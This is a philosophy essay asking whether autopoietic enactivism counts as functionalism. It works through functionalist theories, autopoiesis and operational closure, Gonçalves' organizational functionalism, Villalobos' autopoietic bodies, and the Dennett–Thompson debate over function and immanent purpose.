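# Is Autopoietic Enactivism a Form of Functionalism?

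## What functionalism and autopoietic enactivism claim

Autopoietic enactivism is a theory in philosophy and cognitive science that traces the mind to the way every living thing keeps producing its own parts. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this self-production autopoiesis in the 1970s. Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo later built an account of cognition on it. Functionalism is an older and better-known view, on which a mental state is defined by its causal role, not its material. Because Maturana and Varela described living things by the relations among their parts and left the material largely open, some philosophers have concluded that enactivism is simply functionalism about whole organisms, though Thompson and Di Paolo disagree.

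### Functionalism and its versions

The usual example is pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses a simplified theory in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, if no stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. This description doesn't mention nerves, so if activity in C-fibres (a kind of nerve fibre) plays the role in humans and a silicon state plays it in Martians, both are in pain when they are in those states. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, meaning that mechanisms with different causal properties can realize one functional property. It gave functionalists an advantage over identity theorists, who equated each type of mental state with a type of neural state and so seemed to deny pain to any creature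 with a brain unlike ours.

Functionalists differ over what kind of role matters. Hilary Putnam, who did most to launch functionalism in the 1960s, took his model from the Turing machine, an idealized computer whose operation can be fully described in a table. Each line of the table specifies that if the machine is in state S₁ and receives input I, it goes into state S₂ and produces output O. According to Putnam's machine functionalism, mental states are states of this sort, though he preferred tables that give only the probability of each next state. This improved on behaviourism, which tried to equate mental states with dispositions to behave, because a machine table can represent how the effects of one mental state depend on others. For example, someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. The weakness of machine functionalism is that S₁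 is a state of the entire machine, which can be in only one such state at a time, whereas a person can have a headache and a belief about the weather at once.

Causal-role functionalists therefore drop the table and define many states together. David Lewis supplied the method in 1972, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's. Take the little theory of pain above, replace every mental term with a variable, and assert that something fills each place:

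∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (injury tends to cause x, and x tends to cause y, z and w, and x tends to cause wincing or moaning)

Here x replaces "pain", and y, z and w replace the terms for the belief, the desire and the anxiety, so no mental vocabulary remains. A real theory would need many more clauses, if only to tell y, z and w apart, which this one cannot do. Lewis's method also leaves open what pain itself is. Role functionalists identify it with the property of having some state that plays the role. Realizer functionalists identify it with whatever state plays the role, so for them pain in humans just is C-fibre activity.

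Teleofunctionalists have a stricter notion of function, on which a thing's function is what it is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function, so a heart is defective if it stops pumping but not if it merely stops making noise. On this version of functionalism, a mental state's purpose determines which kind of mental state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports that philosophers who explain mental content in terms of purpose usually understand a thing's function as what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Mind as Neural Software* points out that selection history is only one of several accounts of purpose. On any of these accounts, a thing can fail at its purpose, whereas a causal role only describes what tends to happen.

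Computationalism often appears in the same list, but it is a different kind of claim. It is the view that the brain's functional organization is computational, so that the brain works by manipulating strings of digits according to rules. Combining it with functionalism gives the slogan that the mind is the software of the brain. Many philosophers have accepted or rejected the two together. Paul Churchland, for instance, argued in 2005 that functionalism is false because the brain is not a classical computer.

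Piccinini uses an example from Jerry Fodor, one of functionalism's founders, to show why that inference fails. A camshaft lifts an engine's valves, and that function, together with those of the other parts, explains how the engine generates power. The engine has a functional organization but executes no program. Fodor began with cases like this one but then described psychological theories as lists of instructions, which introduced the confusion. A functionalist can hold that the roles that make up a mind involve mechanical or chemical work that is not computation.

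Replying that everything computes under some description does not help. Cosmologists model galaxies with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule. If that were enough to make a galaxy run a program, we would learn nothing in particular about minds from the slogan about software. The entailment also fails in the other direction, because someone could accept that brains compute and still deny that computation is all there is to a mental state.

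### Autopoiesis in a single cell

Several theories are called enactivism. They all emphasize how organism and environment continually affect each other through perception and movement. *The Embodied Mind*, the 1991 book by Varela, Thompson and Eleanor Rosch that popularized the term, contrasted this view with the idea that cognition consists of inner representations, structures that have meaning because they correspond to things outside. *Living systems*, a critique of the theory, distinguishes enactivists who give central importance to the organization of living things, chiefly Varela, Thompson and Di Paolo, from those who do not, such as Susan Hurley, Alva Noë, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin. The dispute about functionalism concerns only the first group.

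Autopoietic enactivists start with the cell. A cell's membrane holds in the catalysts that its chemical reactions need. Without the membrane, the catalysts would drift apart, and the reactions would stop or proceed at a very different rate. The reactions in turn produce the molecules that repair the membrane. In *Life and mind*, Thompson (2004) lists three criteria of autopoiesis: the system must have a boundary, there must be a network of molecular reactions inside it, and that network must produce both itself and the boundary. He takes these to be necessary and sufficient for minimal life. A car factory also has walls and a network of processes, but it isn't autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than itself and relies on outside builders for its walls.

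Maturana and Varela's own definition, reproduced in the Principia Cybernetica Web's *Autopoietic Machine*, is more abstract. An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components, which in turn regenerate the network and make it a concrete unit in space. They used "machine" to mean any system that can be characterized by how its components interact, rather than an artefact.

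The definition relies on a distinction between organization and structure, and the whole debate depends on it. A system's organization is the set of relations that must hold among its components for it to be a system of its kind. Its structure is the actual components and relations that realize the organization in a particular case. A yeast cell and a bacterium differ greatly in structure but share the autopoietic organization. Within one cell, the structure changes from minute to minute as nutrients come in and waste goes out, but the organization must stay the same or the cell dies. Thompson calls this "needful freedom", a phrase from the philosopher Hans Jonas, because the organism is not bound to any particular batch of matter but must keep exchanging matter to exist. The earliest papers use the terms differently. Bich and Arnellos note in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*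 that in 1972 Maturana and Varela still wrote "structure" for what they later called organization.

In *On Machines, Living and Otherwise*, Maturana and Varela (1980) concluded that the properties of any machine's components "are irrelevant and can be any", except for those that take part in the interactions constituting the system. This would sound familiar to a functionalist, but the exception is large. A membrane molecule must be able to join others in a closed sheet, and the cell's own reactions must be able to make it, so much of its chemistry may be relevant.

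### From autonomy to sense-making

Brains and immune systems also seem to keep themselves going, although neither builds itself a membrane. In 1979, Varela generalized autopoiesis into a broader notion, autonomy, to cover such cases. Thompson and Stapleton (2008), in *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, state his three conditions. The processes of an autonomous system depend on one another to be generated and to be realized as a network; they make the system a unity in whatever domain they exist; and they determine a range of possible interactions with the world. A cell meets all three conditions because its metabolism and membrane sustain each other, make the cell a chemical unit distinct from its surroundings, and determine which substances can enter and what those substances do inside.

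Varela calls this mutual dependence operational closure, and in *The Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson give a procedure for identifying it. A scientist intervenes on various processes and draws an arrow from A to B whenever stopping A makes B stop. Merely influencing B is not enough. Turning down a thermostat changes a room's temperature, but the temperature is still regulated. Unplugging the air conditioning stops the regulation, so only this intervention justifies an arrow. A network is operationally closed when every process in it has an arrow from another process in the network and an arrow to another. Although the scientist chooses which processes to study, the dependencies between them determine whether the network is closed.

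A system that is closed in this sense can still depend on things that don't depend on it, as plants depend on the sun, and any physical system of this kind has to take in energy and matter. Closure alone is a weak requirement, because the cells of a cellular automaton at equilibrium can hold one another in place and so satisfy the definition trivially. Di Paolo therefore adds a requirement of precariousness, meaning that the system's processes would run down without the organization they sustain.

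Autopoiesis alone does not give a system anything like a mind. A cell either keeps producing itself or falls apart, and the definition of autopoiesis provides no basis for calling one living condition better for the cell than another. Yet organisms can be stressed, tired or sick without being dead. In 2005 Di Paolo proposed adding adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect and counter tendencies that would take it outside the range in which it survives.

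The standard illustration is a bacterium in water where sugar is more concentrated in one direction. Receptors in its membrane respond to the sugar around it. The bacterium tumbles about until it happens on an orientation that increases its exposure, then swims towards the higher concentration, so its movement and its sensing affect each other. The sugar molecule has its chemical structure whether or not any bacterium is near, but it is food, and more of it is better than less, only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. Enactivists call this sense-making, meaning behaviour in relation to norms and significance that a system sets up by its own activity. Teleofunctionalists who appeal to selection locate the norm in the history of the bacterium's ancestors, whereas enactivists locate it in what the bacterium needs now to continue existing.

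One could object that metabolism plays no role in this story, since receptors wired to flagella would produce the same swimming in a bacterium that had no use for sugar. Researchers studied the behaviour for decades as if it were independent of metabolism, but Di Paolo and Thompson cite evidence that this assumption is often wrong. Some species are not attracted to chemicals that resemble an attractant and excite their sensors but that they cannot metabolize. This fits the enactivist account, though the evidence covers only some species, and a bacterium that swam towards such chemicals would fit the account less well.

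Whether sense-making counts as cognition is partly a matter of vocabulary. Thompson argued in 2004 that autopoiesis brings about an individual, that an individual has an environment that matters to it, that to have such an environment is to make sense of it, and that sense-making is a minimal form of cognition. Margaret Boden had objected that this sort of reasoning confuses cognition with adaptation. Thompson replied that being adapted is a background condition of all life, while sense-making is the activity that maintains it. Four years later, Thompson and Stapleton conceded a gap in the argument, accepting Di Paolo's point that autopoiesis without adaptivity is not sufficient for sense-making. They also declined to dispute whether bacteria are cognitive or only "proto-cognitive". Thompson did not think that sense-making necessarily involves consciousness.

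The thesis of life-mind continuity survives these revisions. It holds that life and mind share basic principles of organization, and that the principles characteristic of mind are an enriched version of those fundamental to life. In a bacterium, adaptive autonomy takes the form of a self-producing cell that regulates its exchanges with the world. In an animal with a nervous system, it takes more complex forms, in which perception and movement also sustain each other.

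### Three separate questions

The claim that organization makes the mind does not by itself imply that a computer could have one. There are three separate questions to answer. Is enactivism functionalist, in that it makes cognition a matter of causal role? Is it substrate-independent, so that systems of any material able to support the right organization could have cognition? And could software have the organization that enactivism requires?

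The answer to the first question can be yes even if the answer to the second is no. Suppose a theory defines pain by its causal role but specifies the inputs and outputs as activity in particular human sensory receptors and motor neurons. The theory is functionalist, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on theories of this type, creatures with different neural structures could not share our mental states even if they matched us in behaviour. The answer to the second question can also be a matter of degree. Thompson allows for what he calls compositional plasticity, in which the material can differ as long as the relevant mechanism and causal properties stay the same. This is much weaker than allowing any material at all.

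Answering yes to the second question also does not settle the third. A pump can be made of heart muscle or of steel and rubber, but a program that calculates blood flow, however precisely, does not move any blood. If self-production is like pumping in this respect, many materials might support it, but no software would.

Answering no to the first question leaves the second open. Squareness is not a causal role, yet wood, steel and chalk can all be square. An enactivist can therefore reject functionalism without claiming that minds must be made by carbon chemistry. An enactivist who rules out software has ruled out only programs. A machine that rebuilt its own failing circuits would be a different candidate for having a mind from a program that computes the behaviour of a cell, even if the same machine ran the program.

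## The argument that defining life by organization is a functionalist move

The textual case for calling autopoietic enactivism a kind of functionalism comes from Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980). They wrote that a machine's organization is "independent of the properties of its components which can be any", so many kinds of components can realize the same machine. They contrasted explaining a body's fall by the properties of matter with explaining a control plant's organization by relations, regardless of which bodies stand in those relations. Maturana and Varela wanted to explain living things in the second way, and they extended this to the origin of life. They thought that problem was "not a chemical one", and asked "what relations the molecules or any constitutive units should satisfy" rather than which molecules took part.

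The exception for properties that the relations require still applies to energy. Cells run many reactions on ATP, a molecule that carries energy. Maturana and Varela assigned these energy relations to the structure rather than to the autopoietic organization, because the organization can exist only if a cell's particular molecules can supply the energy. Functionalists accept the same kind of limit, since a camshaft must be made of something rigid enough to lift valves.

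These passages, together with what enactivists added later, support the following argument:

1. A physical system is alive if and only if it has the autopoietic organization.
2. To have an organization is to have components that stand in certain relations, and any components able to stand in them will do.
3. The relations in the autopoietic organization are causal: processes produce components, and the components keep the processes going.
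4. If membership of a kind depends on a pattern of causal relations, and not on the material that stands in them, the kind is functional.
5. Life is therefore a functional kind.
6. A living system has cognition because it is autonomous and adaptive, and autonomy and adaptivity are also patterns of causal relations.
7. Cognition is therefore a functional kind too, and autopoietic enactivism is functionalism about whole organisms.

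Maturana and Varela state the premise about life in nearly these words. The argument also needs the premise that the relations are causal, because other relations would not be enough for functionalism. A crystal also has an organization in their sense, but that organization consists of the relative positions of its components, and a position in a lattice, like squareness, is not a causal role.

Critics can more easily dispute the premise about functional kinds. Functionalists usually define a state by what it does within a larger system, and a whole organism is not a state of anything larger. Thompson denies that an organization is a function. Maturana and Varela refused to explain living things by functions or purposes, which they thought observers add when they describe a machine in a wider context. But they were rejecting function in the sense of what a thing is for. In the same book they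 wrote that the components of an autopoietic system "are defined by their role in the autopoiesis", and causal-role functionalism needs only this sense of function.

### Gonçalves' organizational functionalism

Gonçalves (2025) develops the functionalist reading at length in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, a doctoral dissertation at Central European University. He thinks that autopoietic theorists define a living organism by its organization rather than its material. He therefore opposes a familiar argument that nobody can be both an enactivist and a functionalist. According to that argument, enactivists think that cognition requires a living organism, while functionalists think that any suitable material will do. The two views would conflict in this way only if being a living organism depended on being made of a particular material.

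Gonçalves reaches this view through an old problem in biology. Every known living thing consists of cells, but a biologist who defines life as cellular only records that fact without explaining it. An explanation would have to specify the organization of a cell without using the notion of a cell or relying on the structures that cells on Earth happen to have. He concludes that "what is needed is a functionalist theory of life", and he takes autopoiesis to be one.

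Functionalists usually apply multiple realizability to single mental states such as pain, but Gonçalves applies it to the whole living organization. On his account, any system that was self-producing, adaptive and autonomous would be both alive and cognitive, whether it was made of carbon, silicon or something else. An ordinary functionalist would count a silicon state that played the role of pain as pain even in a machine that did not produce itself, but Gonçalves would not. He calls the view "organizational functionalism" and contrasts it with views based on inputs and outputs or on the manipulation of symbols.

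His other argument concerns the step from autopoiesis to autonomy. A human being has no single boundary equivalent to a cell's membrane, since food enters through the gut rather than the skin. Maturana and Varela called multicellular organisms "second-order" autopoietic systems, which Gonçalves finds ad hoc. In passages Gonçalves quotes from *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson left open whether such organisms are autopoietic and suggested that an insect colony might be autonomous without being autopoietic. Thompson cared whether a system produces and regulates its own "functional boundary", not which physical structure realizes it. Gonçalves regards this step as a functionalist move because it puts organization ahead of any particular implementation.

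He then uses the step to settle a conflict with extended cognition, the view that things outside the body can be parts of a mind. In Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 thought experiment, Inga recalls a museum's address from memory, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always relies on. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what biological memory does for Inga. An autopoietic theorist seems bound to disagree, because no self-produced membrane encloses Otto and his notebook. According to Gonçalves, the pair is autonomous but not autopoietic, and its boundary is the closure of reading, writing, thinking and remembering, which sustain one another while Otto carries out a task.

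Otto's notebook is weak evidence that enactivism was functionalist to begin with. *Thinking with things* (Peeters, 2019) explains that philosophers usually count the extended mind as functionalist because of Clark and Chalmers' parity principle, the principle that if we would call a process cognitive in the head, we should also call it cognitive outside the head. An enactivist who accepts the notebook as part of Otto's memory on those grounds has already accepted functionalism about memory. The notebook also cannot have prompted Varela to generalize autopoiesis, since he did so in 1979 with brains and immune systems in mind. The problem of multicellular organisms is better evidence, because one can notice that skin does not filter food without being a functionalist.

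### Operational closure as a Ramsey sentence

If the definition of autonomy relied on some particular material, Lewis's method of replacing terms with variables should expose it. Take a simple theory of a yeast cell: its metabolism depends on the upkeep of its membrane, and the upkeep of its membrane depends on its metabolism. Let D(x, y) mean that x depends on y, in the sense that stopping y makes x stop. Replacing the names of the two processes with variables gives:

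∃x ∃y (x ≠ y, and D(x, y), and D(y, x))

A candle flame satisfies this sentence too. Burning vaporizes the wax, and the vaporized wax feeds the burning, so if either process stops, the other stops as well. Real organisms have many more processes, and the general definition of operational closure becomes:

∃P₁ … ∃Pₙ (the processes are distinct, n ≥ 2, and for every Pᵢ there is another Pⱼ such that D(Pᵢ, Pⱼ), and another Pₖ such that D(Pₖ, Pᵢ))

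In words, there are processes P₁ to Pₙ such that each depends on another and enables another. Apart from logical vocabulary, the sentence contains only the terms "process" and "depends on". It has no terms for carbon, lipids or neurons. It also has no terms for inputs or outputs, whereas the sentence about pain still contained "injury" and "wincing". Since dependence is causal, the definition contains only a pattern of causal relations.

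Ramsey's technique works on any theory, so the rewriting proves less than it may seem to. Replacing "carbon" with a variable in a theory of diamonds would not change the fact that diamonds are made of carbon. The test is whether a theorist can drop the material term and still be describing the same thing, and the definition of closure had no material term to drop.

This use of the method also differs from Lewis's own. The sentence about pain gives x a distinct role, as the state that injury causes, whereas every process in the closure sentence meets the same condition. The closure sentence therefore describes a kind of system without distinguishing one process from another, let alone picking out a belief or a pain. This suits Gonçalves, who applies multiple realizability to whole organizations, but he would need further clauses to account for particular mental states. Adaptivity, for instance,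 would require one process that responds when the system drifts towards breakdown and a second, triggered by the first, that counters the drift. These clauses would not mention a material either.

The sentence is also too weak to pick out an individual. The processes of two bacteria in different oceans, taken together, satisfy its definition, because each process depends on and enables another in the same cell. Varela's further condition, that the processes make the system a unity, should exclude the pair. One way to add this condition to the sentence is to require a chain of dependence from every process in the network to every other. This requirement is purely relational, so it leaves the functionalist reading as strong as before.

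It does cause trouble for the notebook. Reading and writing plausibly form a closed loop, since Otto would soon have nothing current to read if he stopped writing, and would probably stop writing if he could never read his entries. His metabolism supports this loop but does not depend on it, just as the sun supports a plant without depending on it. If he lost the notebook, his metabolism would continue. Gonçalves can therefore say that Otto's routine of reading and writing is autonomous, but not that the living Otto and his notebook make up one autonomous system. A better example for him would be an Otto who would die without his written reminders to take insulin.

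### What changes when "molecular" is added

Maturana and Varela's 1980 definition of autopoiesis refers to components and the space in which they exist, but does not require the components to be molecules. For an autopoietic machine to count as living, they added only that it must exist in physical space. Later enactivists are stricter. Thompson treats autopoiesis as the special case of autonomy in which the closed processes are those of molecular production.

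We can write this into the sentence by adding that each Pᵢ is a chemical reaction that produces molecules on which other reactions in the network depend. The word "molecule" stays, as "injury" did, rather than being replaced by a variable, so the definition now includes a condition on what the system is made of.

The condition excludes Otto's loop, because reading does not produce the molecules that writing needs. It would exclude even the Otto who depends on reminders for his insulin. *Living beings as autopoietic bodies* (Villalobos, 2019) discusses a similar case, in which a device regulates a patient's insulin through a wireless link to a smartphone. Villalobos accepts that the patient's control system extends beyond the body, but not that the patient's autopoiesis does, because no chemical reactions run through the phone.

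The sentence still allows much variation in material. It does not specify any chemical element, so an organism with an unfamiliar chemistry would qualify if its reactions produced the substances that take part in them. Autopoiesis would then be functionalist in form with a material restriction, like the theory of pain that specifies its inputs as activity in human sensory receptors.

The importance of the restriction to molecules depends on the reason for it. An enactivist might treat it as basic, so that a system without molecules could not be autopoietic whatever it did. Or she might use "molecular" as shorthand for what molecules can do. Bich and Arnellos lean towards the second view when they argue that autopoiesis is possible only in domains with the same transformative properties as the molecular one. If so, we can replace "molecules" with "units that transform one another into new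 kinds of unit", and the definition again names no particular material. Chemists and physicists would then have to determine whether anything besides molecules fits that description. Maturana and Varela's remark about "any constitutive units" supports this reading, at least for the original theory.

Adding "molecular" also excludes less than some of its defenders suppose. A candle flame still meets the definition, because its reactions are chemical and sustain one another. So does an autocatalytic network, a set of reactions whose products speed up other reactions in the set. Hardly any biologist would call either alive. *Are living beings extended autopoietic systems?* (Villalobos and Razeto-Barry, 2020) concluded that the original theory was excessively disembodied, and proposed that living beings are autopoietic bodies, not merely autopoietic systems. Maturana objected that the word "molecular"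 already restricts the theory to discrete bodies. Villalobos replied that if "molecular" implied "discrete", Maturana would not need to keep adding "discrete" himself.

Villalobos defines a body as a system that resists the scattering of its components. In an autopoietic body, this resistance and the body's self-production must each be necessary for the other. A network of reactions in a test tube does not qualify, because the glass would be there without the reactions. This definition is only partly a retreat from functionalism. A bacterium holds together through its membrane and the consistency of its interior, while a star holds together by gravity. Villalobos allows all of these, and writes that the structural properties "may be any as long as they effectively play such a role". His account of what holds a body together is therefore a causal-role account, with the added spatial requirement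 that the parts stay close together.

Peeters (2019), in *Steering away from multiple realization*, objects to this requirement on functionalist grounds, arguing that a theory is more general and robust if it allows many physical realizations, including ones whose parts are far apart. But generality is an advantage only if the additional cases belong in the theory, and the candle flame does not. Peeters also imagines a case that he thinks does belong, in which a machine keeps a brain alive in one place and a wireless link connects it to a sensing and moving body somewhere else. The whole would act, communicate and presumably experience as we do, so he rejects the claim that it is not alive.

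Villalobos answers that there are two living beings, because the machine, not the distant body, sustains the brain's metabolism. He calls the link between brain and body "functional, not poietic", meaning that neither produces the other's components. He adds that the example supports a functionalist theory of life without autopoiesis. Both arguments have force, because Peeters counts one system on the basis of its mind, while Villalobos counts two on the basis of their metabolisms. If both are right, one mind can belong to two living things. A functionalist could easily accept that, but an enactivist who thinks that the mind grows out of the organization of a single living being could not, and would have to decide whether the causal role that matters is producing components or coordinating behaviour.

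### Which functionalism this would be

Machine functionalism fits autopoiesis badly, because Putnam's tables pair inputs with outputs, and Maturana and Varela held that autopoietic machines have neither. Outside events perturb a cell, and the cell changes in ways that compensate. An observer who calls the perturbations inputs and the compensations outputs is describing the cell as if it were a machine for making something other than itself. A table based on that description might predict the cell's behaviour very well and still omit its self-production.

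Causal-role functionalism fits much better, provided it identifies autonomy with the role and not with whatever fills it. On the realizer version, autonomy would be one set of reactions in yeast and another in a bacterium. But Maturana and Varela introduced organization as what the two organisms have in common. So autonomy must be the property of having some processes or other that stand in the right relations.

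The 1980 book rules out teleofunctionalism by describing living systems as "purposeless". Varela later came to think that organisms have purposes of their own. An enactivist who follows him can say that a bacterium's receptors are for finding food, which is a teleofunctionalist claim if purposes need not come from natural selection. Gonçalves sometimes writes this way, as when he calls cognition "the function of maintaining a living identity". But causal roles, without purposes, are enough for his argument from multiple realizability.

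The closure sentence does not imply computationalism, because the processes need not manipulate digits or follow a program. It also doesn't rule out computers, and in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017) argue that a physically built Turing machine can be operationally closed.

Villalobos suggests another way to resist the functionalist label. He denies that "autopoietic body" is a definition of a living being, and compares his formula to the discovery that water is H₂O. But the formula is closer to psychofunctionalism, whose defenders look to science rather than the everyday meanings of words to find out which causal roles make up the mind. The comparison with water makes it sound like the identity theory, which functionalism was meant to replace, but "autopoietic body" doesn't specify any chemical elements, as "H₂O" does.

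### Gonçalves' return to the living cell

Gonçalves argues that life and cognition could exist in any suitable material, but he adds that organisms, and people coupled with their tools, are "without exception, materially grounded in" living cells. In his view, the concept of autonomy is never fully independent of this biological foundation, though he allows that the foundation might be "some other hypothetical structure that is functionally equivalent" to a cell.

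If he only means that every autonomous system we know of depends on cells, a functionalist can accept the qualification, just as she can accept that every mind we know of depends on a brain. If he means that nothing without cells could be autonomous, he contradicts his own claim about silicon, unless the phrase about functional equivalence removes the contradiction. Whether it does depends on what the hypothetical structure has to match. If the structure only has to be operationally closed, the qualification adds nothing to the definition of autonomy. If it has to produce its own components and boundary, as a cell does, then closure alone is not enough, and every autonomous system must ultimately depend on autopoiesis in some material or other.

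The last option fits his text best, but it conflicts with his account of the step to autonomy. He introduces autopoiesis as a functional description of life, but when he discusses the step, he says that autopoiesis has a structural and material definition and that only autonomy has a functional one, which is why he regards the step as functionalist. He cannot keep both descriptions. If autopoiesis is tied to a material, a silicon organism could not have the foundation he requires. If autopoiesis is functional, the step to autonomy only replaces a demanding functional definition with a looser one, so it cannot show that enactivism became functionalist by taking it.

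His thesis is consistent if he gives up the argument from the step and relies on the one from the definition of life. A silicon system could then still be alive, but only if it were built from parts that produce themselves. A tool such as Otto's notebook could at most extend the activity of a body that already produced itself.

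## Whether an organization is the same as a function

Functionalists had noticed the resemblance between their view and enactivism before Gonçalves did. *Consciousness, Life, & the Enactive Approach* (Schlicht, 2011), in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, collects ten commentaries on Thompson's book *Mind in Life*, with his reply to each. Two of the commentators, Daniel Dennett and Robert Van Gulick, thought Thompson's view was closer to functionalism than he did.

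In *Shall we tango?*, Dennett (2011), a longtime defender of functionalism, called the ideas in the book "often truly excellent" but not revolutionary. He thought they corrected textbook oversimplifications, and that reformers like himself had already made the necessary concessions. Thompson (2011), in *Reply to Commentaries*, reports that Dennett described Maturana's approach to autopoiesis as reverse engineering, which means working out what the parts of a device are for, and said that Thompson's own exposition revealed its "functionalistic rationales". Van Gulick saw a convergence between Thompson's view and the teleofunctionalism of William Lycan, who explains mental states by the jobs they do in an organism.

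### Having an organization and having a job

Thompson replied to Dennett that autopoiesis is a theory of organization, and that the notion of function, in the engineering sense, does not help explain an autonomous organization. Dennett recommends the "design stance", predicting what a thing will do by treating it as designed for some task, and he holds that this works as well for organisms as for artefacts. Thompson accepts that it works, but he thinks it represents an organism as heteronomous, or controlled from outside, and so leaves out how the organism keeps producing its own organization. He also denies that its success shows that organisms are natural artefacts, because a useful way of interpreting something may not match what the thing is.

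Dennett asked why we cannot view a system both as a source of its own activity and as a device that turns inputs into outputs. Thompson agreed that we can, and had written in the book that whether a system counts as autonomous depends partly on what we choose to treat as the system. He insisted only that viewing a system from outside can hide patterns that come from its internal dynamics. So they disagree partly about which explanations are useful.

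They disagreed more sharply about motor proteins, which haul cargo along fibres inside cells. Dennett called them "little porters" and counted them as agents. Thompson replied that an agent must produce and maintain its own organization, regulate its own exchanges with its surroundings, and generate the norms for those exchanges. A swimming bacterium does all this, but a motor protein does not. If orchestrated movement were enough, he added, planets would be agents too. Dennett kept to his broader usage, and *Cognition all the way down* (Levin and Dennett, 2020) urged biologists to understand cells and tissues, as well as organisms, as agents with agendas.

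The protein example supports Thompson on one point, that having the autopoietic organization is different from having a function in the engineer's sense. A motor protein has a function in the cell but does not produce itself, while a bacterium produces itself and need not have a function in anything larger.

Causal-role functionalism does not depend on that sense. On Putnam's account, pain is one state in a machine table, but being able to feel pain at all consists in having a suitable table, which is a form of organization. Thompson told another commentator, Michael Wheeler, that the definition of autonomy "leaves entirely open" which processes stand in the required relations. A functionalist could say the same about whatever occupies a causal role. Most functionalists would still disagree with Thompson about which organization matters, because they do not think that a mind has to produce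 or maintain itself. His reply separates enactivism from teleofunctionalism, and from any functionalism that defines a mind by its inputs and outputs, but not from causal-role functionalism about whole organisms.

### Purposes from outside and from within

Lycan set out his teleofunctionalism in his 1987 book *Consciousness*, and he was still happy with it when asked years later, according to the blog post *Teleofunctionalism Uber Alles?* In *Normativity without Artifice*, a dissertation that Lycan supervised, Bauer (2007) says part of the theory's attraction is that a mental state with a job can do it badly, for example by misrepresenting the world.

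Thompson objected that Lycan's functions are extrinsic, whereas an organism's purposiveness is immanent. A corkscrew's purpose is extrinsic because it comes from the people who make and use the corkscrew. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) explains that philosophers have long contrasted such artefacts with organisms, which appear to have purposes of their own. Thompson takes the idea of immanent purpose from Kant, who called an organism a natural purpose. Each part of an organism produces the other parts and is produced by them, so the whole organizes itself and nobody outside has to supply its purpose.

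It is less obvious that teleofunctionalists put purposes outside the organism. Most of them appeal to natural selection, which, unlike a user, has no intentions. It favoured hearts because of what they did for the animals that had them. Thompson objects that teleofunctionalists usually treat selection as an outside force acting on organisms. He thinks this leaves out how organisms help to generate selection through their own self-organization.

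A teleofunctionalist could change her view of evolution and keep the rest of her theory. Hutto (2011) suggested something similar in *Philosophy of mind's new lease on life*, published in the same issue, arguing that theories of mental representation were already moving towards Thompson's position. Thompson largely agreed. He saw no reason why the revised theories could not also stop treating selection as an outside force, though he suspected that they would then look very different from the originals.

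He also allows that parts of an organism can have extrinsic purposes. Engineers give an artificial leg its purpose, yet the leg can become part of a person's immanently purposive life. Immanent purposiveness depends on how the whole system maintains itself, and the system's parts can have different origins.

Thompson says that autonomy and adaptivity are each necessary for immanent purposiveness and together sufficient for it. Both are patterns of causal relations, so immanent purposiveness looks like a functional property of the whole organism, which a causal-role functionalist can accept. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, distinguish two attitudes to purposiveness. Kant was committed to mechanism, and philosophers who follow him try to understand how the organization of parts into a whole realizes purposiveness. Hegel called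 teleology "the truth of" mechanism, and Gambarotto and Mossio associate enactivism with this stance. An enactivist who followed Kant would have no objection here to functionalism. One who followed Hegel would deny that mechanism is a more basic notion than teleology, but would need an argument that goes beyond the definition of autonomy.

The appeal to immanent purpose is also hard to reconcile with Thompson's answer to Dennett. If a bacterium has the purpose of staying alive, its membrane serves that purpose by holding in the catalysts, and most biologists would call this the membrane's function. Thompson could reply that the parts have functions only because of the organization, so functions cannot explain the organization. This reply would be consistent, and it is close to theories that define functions by closure, but Thompson would then be accepting functions, though with a different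 source from Lycan's. Maturana avoids the problem by refusing to attribute purposes to living systems. *Living systems* examines this as one of the main differences between his approach and enactivism.

### Reduction and sub-agents

Van Gulick quoted a passage in which Lycan proposed to explain the mental in non-mental terms by homuncular decomposition. To explain how someone recognizes a face, for example, we imagine a team of sub-agents, or homunculi, in which one finds edges, another measures the distances between features, and a third compares the result with memory. We then replace each homunculus with a team of less intelligent ones, and continue until a simple mechanism can do each job. If this works, we have explained an intelligent ability without assuming that its most basic parts are intelligent.

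Thompson thinks the method fails for complex systems, in which the parts affect one another so much that we cannot assign each a job separately. He doubts, for instance, that engineers' distinction between a controller and the thing it controls applies to the brain. He quotes the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who wrote that explaining a whole as a composition of parts "arbitrarily breaks the chain of reciprocal determinations".

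This is true of organisms to varying degrees. Biologists have learned much by studying a bacterium's receptors apart from its metabolism, although that separation does not hold in some species. Either way, the objection does not affect Lewis's kind of functionalism, which defines all the roles together and does not require breaking the system into sub-agents. Nor does the objection favour any particular material. Merleau-Ponty had physical systems in mind as well as living ones, and Thompson's examples include soap bubbles and convection rolls, the circulating currents that form in water, oil or air heated from below.

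Thompson also rejects Lycan's aim, because he does not believe that mental terms can be translated into non-mental ones. If he is right, this is also a problem for Lewis, whose method replaces every mental term with a variable. But psychofunctionalists do not need to offer a translation, because they leave it to science to discover which causal role pain is.

Many functionalists accept some form of non-reductive physicalism, the view that everything mental depends on the physical but does not reduce to it. Van Gulick thought it odd that Thompson had left this view out of his survey of positions on consciousness. Thompson replied that the view is "arguably" unstable, and that its defenders end up either denying that there are mental states or accepting non-physical properties. This worry is familiar, but Thompson does not give the argument for it in his reply.

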